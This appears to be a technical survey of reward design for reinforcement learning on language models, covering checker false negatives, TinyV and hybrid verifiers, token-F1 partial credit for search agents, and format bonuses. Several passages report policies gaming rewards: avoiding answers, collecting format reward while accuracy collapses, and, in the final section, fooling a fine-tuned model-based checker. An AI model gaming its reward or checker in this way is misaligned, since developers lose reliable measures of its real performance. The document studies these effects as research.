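Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for correct answers that were marked wrong, using Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 math problems. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer each problem four times. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had marked wrong.

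Xu and colleagues had two larger language models compare each rejected response with the reference answer, and counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They did not review responses that only one model had accepted, so the true number of correct answers could be higher.

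The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* gives it as a share of all model-generated responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, is much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, the checker accepted about 774,000, and the false-negative rate was about 10%. The rate was higher if many had no boxed answer.

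The most common cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. One of the two language models assigned these causes, so the ranking is less certain than the total.

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, collected 8,000 responses from four models, and had GPT-4o judge them. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's judgments closely matched those of human annotators. The researchers tested the rule-based checkers from verl, Qwen and Hugging Face on the responses from the strongest of the four models. All three had a precision above 99%, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct, but their average recall, the share of correct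 answers they accepted, was only 86%.

According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, average recall in the same paper was 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general-science questions. The mathematics range implies a false-negative rate of 7% to 14%, which fits the rough estimate from Xu and colleagues' data. In general science, the Hugging Face checker missed more than half of the correct answers.

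Recall also fell to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four math sets, and it was lower for reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the rules often misjudge answers to problems that only strong models can solve. The rules could therefore reject more of a policy's correct answers as it improves, although the study compared different models rather than tracking one through training.

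High precision may not hold for more complex answers either. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about equations, matrices and similar answers. In half of the cases they sampled, Math-Verify accepted the answer and o3 rejected it. Human annotators agreed on a verdict in 168 cases and sided with o3 in 94% of them, so Math-Verify must have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejecting correct ones. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it does not show how common either error is.

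### Why training usually continues

A false-negative rate of 14% does little damage if the errors are spread evenly. For the earlier policy that solves 40% of its problems, the chance of a reward falls from 0.4 to 0.344, and the share of groups of eight with no rewards rises from 2% to 3%. That share is 94% when the policy rarely uses the box.

As with correct answers outside the box, the update treats the rejected answers like wrong ones. If the reference is "3 hours" and a group contains both "3 hours" and "180 minutes", the update reinforces the first and discourages the second.

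If a checker rejects a correct answer in minutes because the reference is in hours, the policy may learn to answer in hours. But if the next problem's reference is in minutes, neither unit will always be accepted, and the errors act more like random noise. This may be why these errors persisted when Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard problems with Prime Verifier as the reward. False negatives averaged about 20% of rollouts throughout training.

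The errors also cluster by problem, as in Xin's data. At one point early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts, while the language-model judges found none for only 35%. So 30% of the prompts that seemed unsolved had at least one correct answer. The gap narrowed later, but until then the policy was missing rewards on the problems it solved least often.

Egashira and colleagues measured the effect on final accuracy by rejecting correct answers at random in their decimal arithmetic task:

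| Correct answers rejected | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The paper describes the effect as a delay, which fits Qwen, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps in the 50% run. Even with 16 attempts at each problem, OLMo solved only 87.0% of problems, compared with 96.2% after training with an accurate reward.

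OLMo did better, at 93.0%, under the earlier rule that rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX mark `\[`. It could avoid those rejections by writing its answers differently, but it had no way to avoid random ones.

More computation may not recover the lost accuracy. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that errors of this kind change only the speed of learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with deliberate errors in the reward. Using more rollouts per prompt did not close the accuracy gap, though adding rollouts is different from training for more steps.

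### When a checker rejects every answer of a kind

When the reward rejected answers written in English, Qwen avoided the rejections by switching to Chinese. A policy cannot avoid rejections by changing how it writes if they depend on the problem.

One checker in Xin's audit could not handle unreduced fractions or sets. A policy can learn to reduce fractions, but if the correct answer is a set, it cannot give a number instead and still be correct. If a training run gives a reward of 0 to answers the checker cannot handle, every response in a group will score 0 on a problem whose answer is a set.

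Egashira and colleagues argue that when a checker rejects every answer from one domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. Gupta and Joshi list this among the field's findings, but Egashira and colleagues did not test it. The reasoning is sound for training on that domain alone, but the policy could still improve there by learning from related problems in other domains, and nobody has measured how much.

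Some checkers reject everything in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. In its main results, programs that rejected every test case on their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections, depending on which model had written them. In another batch, about a third of the 222 programs rejected everything. *VerifierBench* did not use these programs for training, but as rewards they would have left about a third of the tasks with no signal. An average false-negative rate would not reveal this, because a modest error on every task could produce the same average.

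### Giving rejected answers a second check

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer to an ordinary math problem, so a second checker only has to look at the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues built TinyV to do this by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half incorrect. TinyV takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning.

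The hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues works in the same order but uses an existing reasoning model of the same size, which explains its judgment before giving it. That probably accounts for much of its higher cost. The table shows average benchmark scores after training with each reward:

| Second checker and policy | Rules only | With second check | Gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
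| TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 | 2.6 | 6% |
| TinyV, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Hybrid, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 | 25.7% |

Most of TinyV's gain came from one of its four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose answers are hard to check. Scores on that benchmark rose by 10.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the average gains on the other three were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers also chose training problems known to produce false negatives, so an ordinary training set should yield a smaller gain.

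The hybrid checker's gain was spread more widely and was largest on the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so better notation can explain little of the gain, and the policy must have become better at solving the problems. However, these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the average difference of two points less certain. On general-science training data, where the rules miss far more correct answers, the hybrid checker's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

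The larger training set improved scores slightly less than the second checker did. Zeng and colleagues' earlier model, which started from the same base model and used about a tenth as much data, averaged 53.2 on these benchmarks. Training on the larger and harder dataset with rewards from the rules alone raised the average by 1.8 points, and adding the second checker raised it by a further 2.3.

A developer could instead remove the problems that are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tried a version of this by training on 5,000 problems with simple answers. The resulting models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math than models trained on harder-to-check problems with the rules alone. So training on hard-to-check problems can be better than leaving them out, even when the reward misses many correct answers, at least if the finished model will have to solve similar problems.

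A second checker also makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues tested theirs on rejected answers from one training set, it accepted half of the correct ones, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because it was applied only to answers the first checker had rejected, the two together still had a precision above 98%. That figure comes from a fixed set of responses. Precision could be lower during training, because policies can learn to produce wrong answers that some checkers of this kind accept.

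### Correcting the update for missed answers

Rechecking every rejected answer corrects individual rewards. Cai and colleagues instead estimate how often the checker makes mistakes and adjust the size of the training update to account for them. They make the estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi.

Suppose the rules accept 200 of 512 responses and reject 312. The small model rechecks 31 of the rejected responses and finds that six are correct, which suggests that about 60 of the 312 are correct. The false-negative rate ρ− is then 60 out of 260 correct answers, or about 23%.

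Cai and colleagues offer two corrections. The backward correction changes the reward itself. In the notation of the earlier noise model, where r is the checker's reward and ρ+ is the false-positive rate, the standard formula is

r_corrected = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

Over many responses, the corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would with a perfect checker. But the formula requires both error rates, and its results become noisy when the denominator is small.

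The forward correction needs only ρ−, the fraction of correct answers that the checker rejects. It reweights responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker. One simple way to do this is to give accepted responses a weight of ρ− and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ−), or +0.23 and −0.77 in the example. The checker accepts 77% of correct answers, so their average weight is 0.77 × 0.23 − 0.23 × 0.77 = 0. It rejects almost all wrong answers, so their average weight is close to −0.77. The update therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, and correct answers gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

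Both corrections have to come after GRPO's group comparison, which would otherwise cancel them. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which suggests that a developer might get some of the benefit by tuning the learning rate.

Gupta and Joshi report that when errors depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real checkers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points, about the same as with TinyV or the hybrid checker.

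A single error rate cannot show which of the rejected answers were correct. If the checker rejects all eight rollouts for a problem, the correction treats them alike, so it cannot help with a class of answers that the checker never accepts. Rechecking individual answers can help in such cases. The forward correction also failed in a study where the reference answers were wrong and matched the policy's mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

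### Why a more accurate checker may add little

xVerify is a family of language models fine-tuned to compare answers. In Huang and colleagues' offline tests, a version with three billion parameters recovered 78% of the correct answers that the Hugging Face rules had missed. The model in their hybrid checker recovered 49%. Yet when xVerify's developers used it as a training reward, it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

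One likely reason is that the policy adapts to its checker. In the same work, the policy learned to add a box to its responses, which made Math-Verify accept them. An offline test counts every unrecognised answer as a miss, but during training the policy can learn to write some of those answers in a form the checker accepts. A better checker therefore helps most with answers that the policy does not learn to rewrite. The hybrid checker raised offline recall by only about three points but still improved the trained model by 2.3 points, so offline accuracy is a poor guide to how much a new checker will help.

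## Partial credit in place of exact match

A checker that recognises every correct answer still gives no reward to a nearly correct one. Partial credit gives such an answer a fraction of the reward. GRPO can then learn from differences in reward within a group even when no rollout is fully correct, but it will also reinforce some wrong answers.

### How token-F1 scores an answer

For questions with short answers in words, the usual form of partial credit is token-F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Token-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

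F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question asks who summed up the work of management in the acronym POSDCORB, and the reference answer is "Luther Gulick". Exact match gives the answer "Gulick" a score of 0. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

F1 counts matching words without regard to meaning. If the reference is "12 December 1991", the wrong answer "12 December 1990" also scores 0.67, because two of its three words match. "180 minutes" scores 0 against "3 hours", although the two are equal. If the answer and the reference are both single numbers, as in GSM8K, F1 can only be 0 or 1, so it adds nothing to exact match.

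The table shows five answers to the question about Gulick, with their GRPO advantages in brackets. The last column adds a floor of 0.1 for answers in a valid format that share no words with the reference.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | F1 with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulick | 0 (0) | 0.67 (+1.38) | 0.67 (+1.38) |
| Luther Gulick and Lyndall Urwick | 0 (0) | 0.57 (+1.06) | 0.57 (+1.03) |
| Henri Fayol | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0.1 (−0.68) |
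| Peter Drucker | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0.1 (−0.68) |
| No answer | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−1.05) |

Under exact match, the policy learns nothing from this group. F1 reinforces the two answers that name Gulick, and the floor also gives a wrong answer a higher reward than no answer.

GRPO's rescaling can turn a little partial credit into a large advantage, as it does with a small format bonus. If only one of five answers shares a word with the reference, its advantage is +2 however low its F1, the same as a lone perfect answer would get. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the wrong date "12 December 1990" when it is the best answer in its group.

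### Three rewards for a small search agent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, a study from Leiden University, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared these three rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the returned passages, and either searches again or answers. Each rollout was limited to 10 turns and 8,192 tokens.

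The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires two to four linked facts. The researchers used GRPO with 64 questions per step and five rollouts per question. They trained the model three times with each reward, using a different random seed each time to set the order of the data and the sampling. Every ten steps they tested the model on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which it had not trained on.

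The untrained model's average exact-match score was 0.092. The table gives the scores after training. The seeds had different compute budgets (180, 230 and 312 steps), so the first four columns use the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, and the last column uses the best from each seed's full budget.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average | Average, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
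| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

Every run improved on the untrained model by a wide margin. The best score, 0.352, came from plain F1 at seed 44 after 310 steps, and that run was still improving when it ended. Within 180 steps, exact match was the worst reward at every seed, even though the benchmarks use exact match for scoring. It also came last when the researchers scored the same answers by F1 or by whether they contained the reference.

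With more training, the ranking was less clear. At seed 44, exact match rose from 0.249 at step 180 to 0.318 at step 310, above the 0.309 for F1 with a floor. Jayadas and colleagues can't rule out that exact match simply starts slowly.

Three seeds is also a small sample. If the three rewards were equally good, a reward picked in advance would come last at all three seeds 3.7% of the time (one in 27). The researchers had picked exact match as the reward to test but hadn't predicted that it would lose, so the 11% chance that any one of the rewards would come last all three times is also relevant.

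They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report its score. Each score is therefore the highest of roughly 18 to 31 noisy measurements, which inflates all the scores, perhaps some more than others. By their own account, only the 6.9-point gap between plain F1 and exact match at seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect, and that gap had halved to 3.4 points by step 310. The study is therefore better evidence that partial credit speeds up learning than that it produces a better final model. It covers only one model and one training set.

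### Learning to finish

Early in training, about 4.5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If all questions were equally hard, 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match, and about 13 of the 64 groups in a step would give the policy something to learn from. The exact-match runs therefore had a weak but nonzero signal from the start. With 16 rollouts per question, only 48% of groups would contain no exact match, and Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might have helped as much as a denser reward.

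They did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so they could not test this explanation directly. But the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients at every seed, which is consistent with a weak signal.

Much of what the F1 runs learned was to give an answer before reaching the token limit. At the first step, 72% to 75% of rollouts contained no valid answer, usually because they hit that limit. Both F1 rewards cut the share of rollouts that hit it to about 1%, while exact match left the share between 10% and 36%, depending on the seed. Exact match gives a finished wrong answer the same zero as an unfinished search, whereas F1 rewards finishing more often because an answer can get partial credit for sharing a word with the reference.

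The difference persisted in the final tests. On the four benchmarks that require linking facts, 22.8% of rollouts from the exact-match runs ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match runs were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. These accuracies are measured on different sets of questions, because the policies didn't all finish the same ones.

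Exact match averaged 0.271, 11% below plain F1's 0.305. If finished answers were equally accurate under both rewards, the difference in how many rollouts finished would put exact match about 12% behind. Partial credit may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the policy to stop and answer, much as Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs seem to have improved by learning to finish within the limit. But finishing more often is not enough by itself, since the floor cut unfinished rollouts by more than half compared with plain F1 and barely changed the average score.

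In a preliminary test, Jayadas and colleagues raised the untrained model's score 6.6-fold by replacing a long system prompt with a short user message, and about another 1.7-fold by choosing the best of 12 wordings. Together, these changes raised the score roughly elevenfold, while the best training run raised it 3.8-fold.

### When F1 taught a policy to stop answering

Exact match won in a similar experiment on larger models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who built TinyV.) They used PPO for 600 steps and tested on the same seven benchmarks. The table shows average exact-match scores:

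| Model | F1 | Exact match | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.321 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.429 |

Even measured by F1, the 7B model did better after training on exact match (0.496) than after training on F1 (0.471).

The F1 runs were unstable. Their scores dropped sharply when the policy learned to avoid answering. It answered a smaller share of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed about the same.

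Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, so the policy loses nothing by not answering. They added two penalties to the F1 reward, subtracting 0.1 when a response contained no search and 0.1 when it contained no answer. The collapse stopped, and F1 with penalties overtook exact match on both models.

Their explanation accounts for the fix's success better than for the collapse. Exact match also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, and it counts more answers as wrong, yet those runs remained stable. The researchers did not add the same penalties to exact match, so the last column doesn't show that F1 is the better reward once the scoring favors answering over not answering. For the 7B model, the margin is only 0.7 points, while scores for a single reward in the Leiden study varied by three to five points between seeds.

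Xu and colleagues did measure answer length, which before the collapse was about 18% greater under F1 than under exact match. An extra word lowers F1 only a little if it is wrong, and it may match the reference, so a policy can gain by hedging, as in "Luther Gulick and Lyndall Urwick". Under exact match, an answer with one extra word gets no credit. Hedging may help explain why the F1-trained model was less accurate, but not why it stopped answering.

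Using PPO also removes one of the main reasons to use F1. Xu and colleagues sampled one response per question, so there was no group of responses whose identical scores could cancel out. A wrong answer could still produce an update if PPO's second network had predicted a higher reward.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier project, R1-Searcher, which found F1 better than exact match at 7 billion parameters, although with only one seed. The floor does not explain the difference either, since their own plain F1 runs had no floor and did not collapse in this way. They conclude that what predicts answer avoidance "remains open".

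### A reward that held while accuracy fell

Verma also warns about partial credit, reporting in a book chapter on graded rewards that a search agent's exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its F1 reward stayed at 0.50.

A later chapter, however, attributes the same figures to a reward with five parts. This reward was the F1 score plus a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, minus penalties for making many searches, repeating queries and writing malformed search calls. Each part counted whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000, the policy made about one search per question and its answers drew heavily on the retrieved text, but they were right less often than at step 500. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again.

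This is evidence against rewarding behaviour separately from correctness, but not much evidence for or against F1. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Two later evaluations of another version of Verma's agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not resolve this conflict, and the 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall.

Verma's solution was to multiply the four extra terms by a factor that is 0 when F1 is 0 and rises with F1, so that the model gets no reward for good search habits unless its answer is at least partly correct. This also relies on partial credit, because with exact match in place of F1, the extra terms would be 0 in every group without a fully correct answer.

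Verma also trained the agent on F1 alone. That run collapsed too. The policy made far more searches than the questions needed, and Verma stopped the run around step 600. In the Leiden study, by contrast, plain F1 nearly halved the number of searches at seed 44, from 6.6 per question to 3.4. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that their token limit discouraged long searches, because a rollout that reached it scored 0, but they did not test this by changing the limit.

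Earlier in the project, replacing a right-or-wrong reward with F1 helped Verma's agent get past a plateau. Verma changed two parts of the algorithm at the same time, so F1 may account for only part of the improvement.

### How half-correct answers can trap a policy

Even if partial credit goes only to answers that deserve it, it can slow learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs. The policy keeps a score for each output and converts the scores into probabilities. During training, each output's score changes at the rate

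probability × (reward − average reward)

An already common output therefore gets a bigger push than a rare one with the same reward. The table shows the pushes that follow from the formula in a case that Shang and colleagues simulated, with one fully correct output, one mediocre output and three bad ones.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Altered reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
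| Fully correct | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast as the fully correct one's. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the fully correct output becomes less likely at first. Once nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output, the average reward is close to 0.8, the fully correct output is rarer than when training began, and learning almost stops. If the mediocre output gets the same low reward as the others, only the fully correct output becomes more likely.

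If a mediocre output is worth 0.8, giving it a low reward is an error, which is why the paper's title calls some errors beneficial. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save any amount of time if the fully correct output is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and outputs so different that learning one has no direct effect on another's score. The last assumption matters most here. In an extension, Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and fully correct outputs have enough in common, moving towards the mediocre one need not stop the policy from reaching the correct one. If the two conflict, the policy may never reach the correct one.

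With GRPO, the policy can still escape the trap if it samples a fully correct rollout. In a group with 95 half-correct rollouts and one fully correct, there are only two reward values, so the fully correct rollout has an advantage of about +9.7, the same as under a right-or-wrong reward. However, partial credit may already have made such rollouts too rare to sample.

### Two instructions at once

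Shang and colleagues then tested the idea with GRPO on real language models. They added the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The constraints came from IFBench, a test of instruction following. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B with 96 rollouts per prompt.

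When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally likely to be satisfied at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

In the setting where the all-or-nothing reward did better on Qwen, though, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the other half. Success depended on whether the policy happened to sample enough fully correct responses. Even runs with the same random seed could end differently, because GPU computations are not perfectly repeatable.

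With other pairs of constraints, one also started out much easier than the other, but Qwen learned both at a similar pace under partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward worked for some of these pairs too. It failed for others, often because Qwen almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. A large gap in starting difficulty is therefore a warning sign for partial credit, but it isn't enough to predict which reward will work.

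### When partial credit helps

Most of these results fit the rule that partial credit helps when fully correct rollouts are too rare to provide much signal and earning more partial credit also makes full success more likely. Exact match is the better choice if full successes already appear regularly, or if the policy can earn partial credit without becoming more likely to succeed fully.

The Leiden runs meet both conditions, because exact matches were rare in groups of five and the policy had to finish its searches to earn either kind of reward. In the IFBench runs where partial credit failed, the policy could keep earning half a point without attempting the harder constraint, and groups of 96 had a fair chance of including a full success under the all-or-nothing reward. Verma's five-part reward also gave credit for habits that the policy could improve without answering correctly.

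Clay and colleagues' step-by-step reward on the AIME problem led the unmodified model to the answer, but the version that started at 0.00% collected partial credit for milestones without ever solving the problem. Exact match would not have helped that version either, since it had no successes to reinforce. Their edit-distance reward also helped some weak starting models and held back a stronger one.

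A developer could try to get both benefits by starting with partial credit and switching to exact match once full successes are common. The experiments described here kept the same reward throughout each run, so they don't show whether the switch would work or when to make it.

The condition does not explain answer avoidance. Xu and colleagues' policy earned no partial credit for giving up, so it was not stuck on a half-correct answer, and exact match gave it no more incentive to keep answering than F1 did. It is also unclear why training on F1 alone led Verma's agent to search too much and the Leiden agent to search less. The IFBench results leave a practical problem as well, because nobody has shown how to tell before training whether a given kind of partial credit will lead a policy to full success or leave it halfway.

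## Wrong answers accepted by flexible rewards

A flexible reward can accidentally credit wrong answers, whereas partial credit does so on purpose. Each extra place or form in which a flexible reward accepts an answer gives wrong responses another way to match. This is the main argument for strict rewards, which usually err by withholding credit from correct work. That slows learning, but when a flexible reward credits something other than a correct answer, GRPO makes that behaviour more common.

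### Three extractors on the same responses

A small experiment from June 2026 compared three extractors, first for measuring accuracy and then as training rewards. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, prompted to solve GSM8K problems and put the final answer between answer tags. The "number anywhere" extractor accepts a response if the reference number appears anywhere in it. "Last number" takes the last number in the response, and "strict tag" takes only the text between the tags.

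To find out how accurate each one was, the experimenter collected 500 responses and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in each. On a separate set of 50 responses, Haiku had agreed with the experimenter's own reading 48 times, and both disagreements turned out to be the experimenter's mistakes. By Haiku's reading, 140 of the 500 responses were correct. The last column gives J from the earlier noise model, calculated from the counts:

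| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number anywhere | 70.3% | 96.4% | 5 of 140 | 57 of 360 | 0.81 |
| Last number | 96.2% | 91.4% | 12 of 140 | 5 of 360 | 0.90 |
| Strict tag | 95.7% | 31.4% | 96 of 140 | 2 of 360 | 0.31 |

The strict extractor almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it misses more than two-thirds of the correct ones because the model often leaves out the tags.

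Judged by J, the last number should make the best reward. The experimenter then trained the model with each extractor, using 100 GSM8K problems and groups of eight. The table shows accuracy on 50 test problems under greedy decoding, as judged by Haiku, and accuracy on randomly sampled responses, as read by the last-number extractor:

| Reward | Greedy, judged by Haiku | Sampled, last number |
|---|---|---|
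| None (before training) | 46% | 26.5% |
| Number anywhere | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Strict tag | 48% | 28.2% |

The most faithful extractor was not the best reward by either measure, but this is weak evidence about which reward is best. Each run used a single seed, and the gap between 32% and 46% is seven answers out of 50. If their answers were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five. The model trained with the strict tag also ranked best among the trained models in one column and worst in the other.

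The strict reward also overstated how much the strict-tag run improved. Strict accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while use of the tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. The share of tagged responses that were correct rose only from about 24% to 30%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain in strict accuracy came from using the tags more often.

### Rewarding the format alone

In an earlier part of the same experiment, one run rewarded only the tags, one rewarded the right number anywhere, and one added the two with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The results after 100 steps, again from one seed each, were:

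| Reward | Responses with tags | Last-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Weighted sum | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When only the tags earned a reward, the policy learned to use them every time and lost nearly all of its accuracy. The experimenter points out that once every response has the tags, every group has zero reward variance, so nothing protects accuracy. This explains why accuracy didn't recover, but it had already fallen to 6.0% by step 20, while the policy was still learning the format. It more likely fell because a quick guess between tags earned the full reward, whereas a long solution could reach the 512-token limit before its closing tag. Response lengths would help to test this, but the experimenter did not report them.

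With the number-anywhere reward, by contrast, the policy almost stopped using the tags. But the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with the same reward, used them more often after training (39.8%) than before (23.0%).

The weighted sum improved both measures, so adding a format bonus to an accuracy reward doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In other runs, however, adding one has stopped accuracy from improving.

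### Adding or gating a format bonus

Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let F be 1 if the format is right and 0 if it is not, and let b be the size of the bonus. An added bonus gives

r = C + bF

and a gated bonus gives

r = C × (1 + bF)

A well-formatted wrong answer receives b under the added bonus but nothing under the gated bonus. Verma recommends gating because, with the added bonus, a policy that can't yet solve the problems can still get the format reward, so its total reward rises while its accuracy stays at zero.

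As with the small format bonus discussed earlier, making b small doesn't remove the problem under GRPO. The table shows the advantages in three groups of four rollouts when b is 0.25:

| Group | Added bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Four wrong, two of them formatted | Formatted +1, unformatted −1 | All 0 |
| Four correct, two of them formatted | Formatted +1, unformatted −1 | Formatted +1, unformatted −1 |
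| One correct but unformatted, one wrong but formatted, two wrong and unformatted | +1.68, −0.15, −0.76, −0.76 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The choice matters most when every answer in a group is wrong, as happens with many groups on hard problems. The added bonus, however small, then makes well-formatted wrong answers more likely.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *QuarkMedSearch* while training a model at Alibaba to answer difficult Chinese medical questions by searching the web. A typical question took about 27 searches and page visits. With an added format bonus, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The model learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before its context window ran out, because a finished response earned the format reward.

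The researchers switched to a reward of 1 for a correct, well-formatted answer, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. This is the gated formula with b = 0.25, up to a constant factor. Correctness then rose steadily, and the format score improved with it. The comparison includes only training curves, with no final test score for the added bonus, so it doesn't show how much the gate improved accuracy.

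An added bonus is riskier when earning it interferes with solving the problem. In the medical task, the easiest way to earn the bonus was to stop searching early, which made a correct answer less likely. The bonus probably did less harm in the small GSM8K experiment because the model could earn it by putting tags around the answer to a complete solution.

If almost no response is correct, gating removes nearly all reward and the policy learns nothing. Verma suggests a supervised warm-up, partial credit or easier problems in that case. Lin and colleagues had already put their model through two rounds of supervised training and removed the questions that were too hard or too easy.

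### A format rule that left the ending open

Tang and colleagues gave a format bonus the same weight as the accuracy reward and still successfully trained a trillion-parameter model. Once nearly every response follows the format, the bonus is the same across a group and cancels out, which may be why adding it did no lasting harm.

However, the strictness of the format rule made a large difference. Responses filled with garbled text under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

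The looser rule didn't penalise the garbled text, but it gave no extra reward for it either. The pressure towards longer responses may have come from the training loss, which at that stage summed the contributions of all tokens without dividing by response length, so a long response with a positive advantage had more influence than a short one. A loose check can therefore do harm even when the behaviour it lets through earns no extra reward.

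### How a policy learns to fool a model-based checker

A language model can recognise more forms of a correct answer than any set of rules, but it can also accept text that isn't an answer. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker that sends answers rejected by the rules to a small reasoning model, and this improved training. They then tried to improve the small model by fine-tuning it to verify answers.

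In offline tests, fine-tuning raised the checker's average recall on answers that the rules had not accepted from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. For about 450 training iterations, the new checker also seemed to work as a reward. Then the training reward surged. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its scores did not show a similar surge. They later fell steeply, and so did test accuracy.

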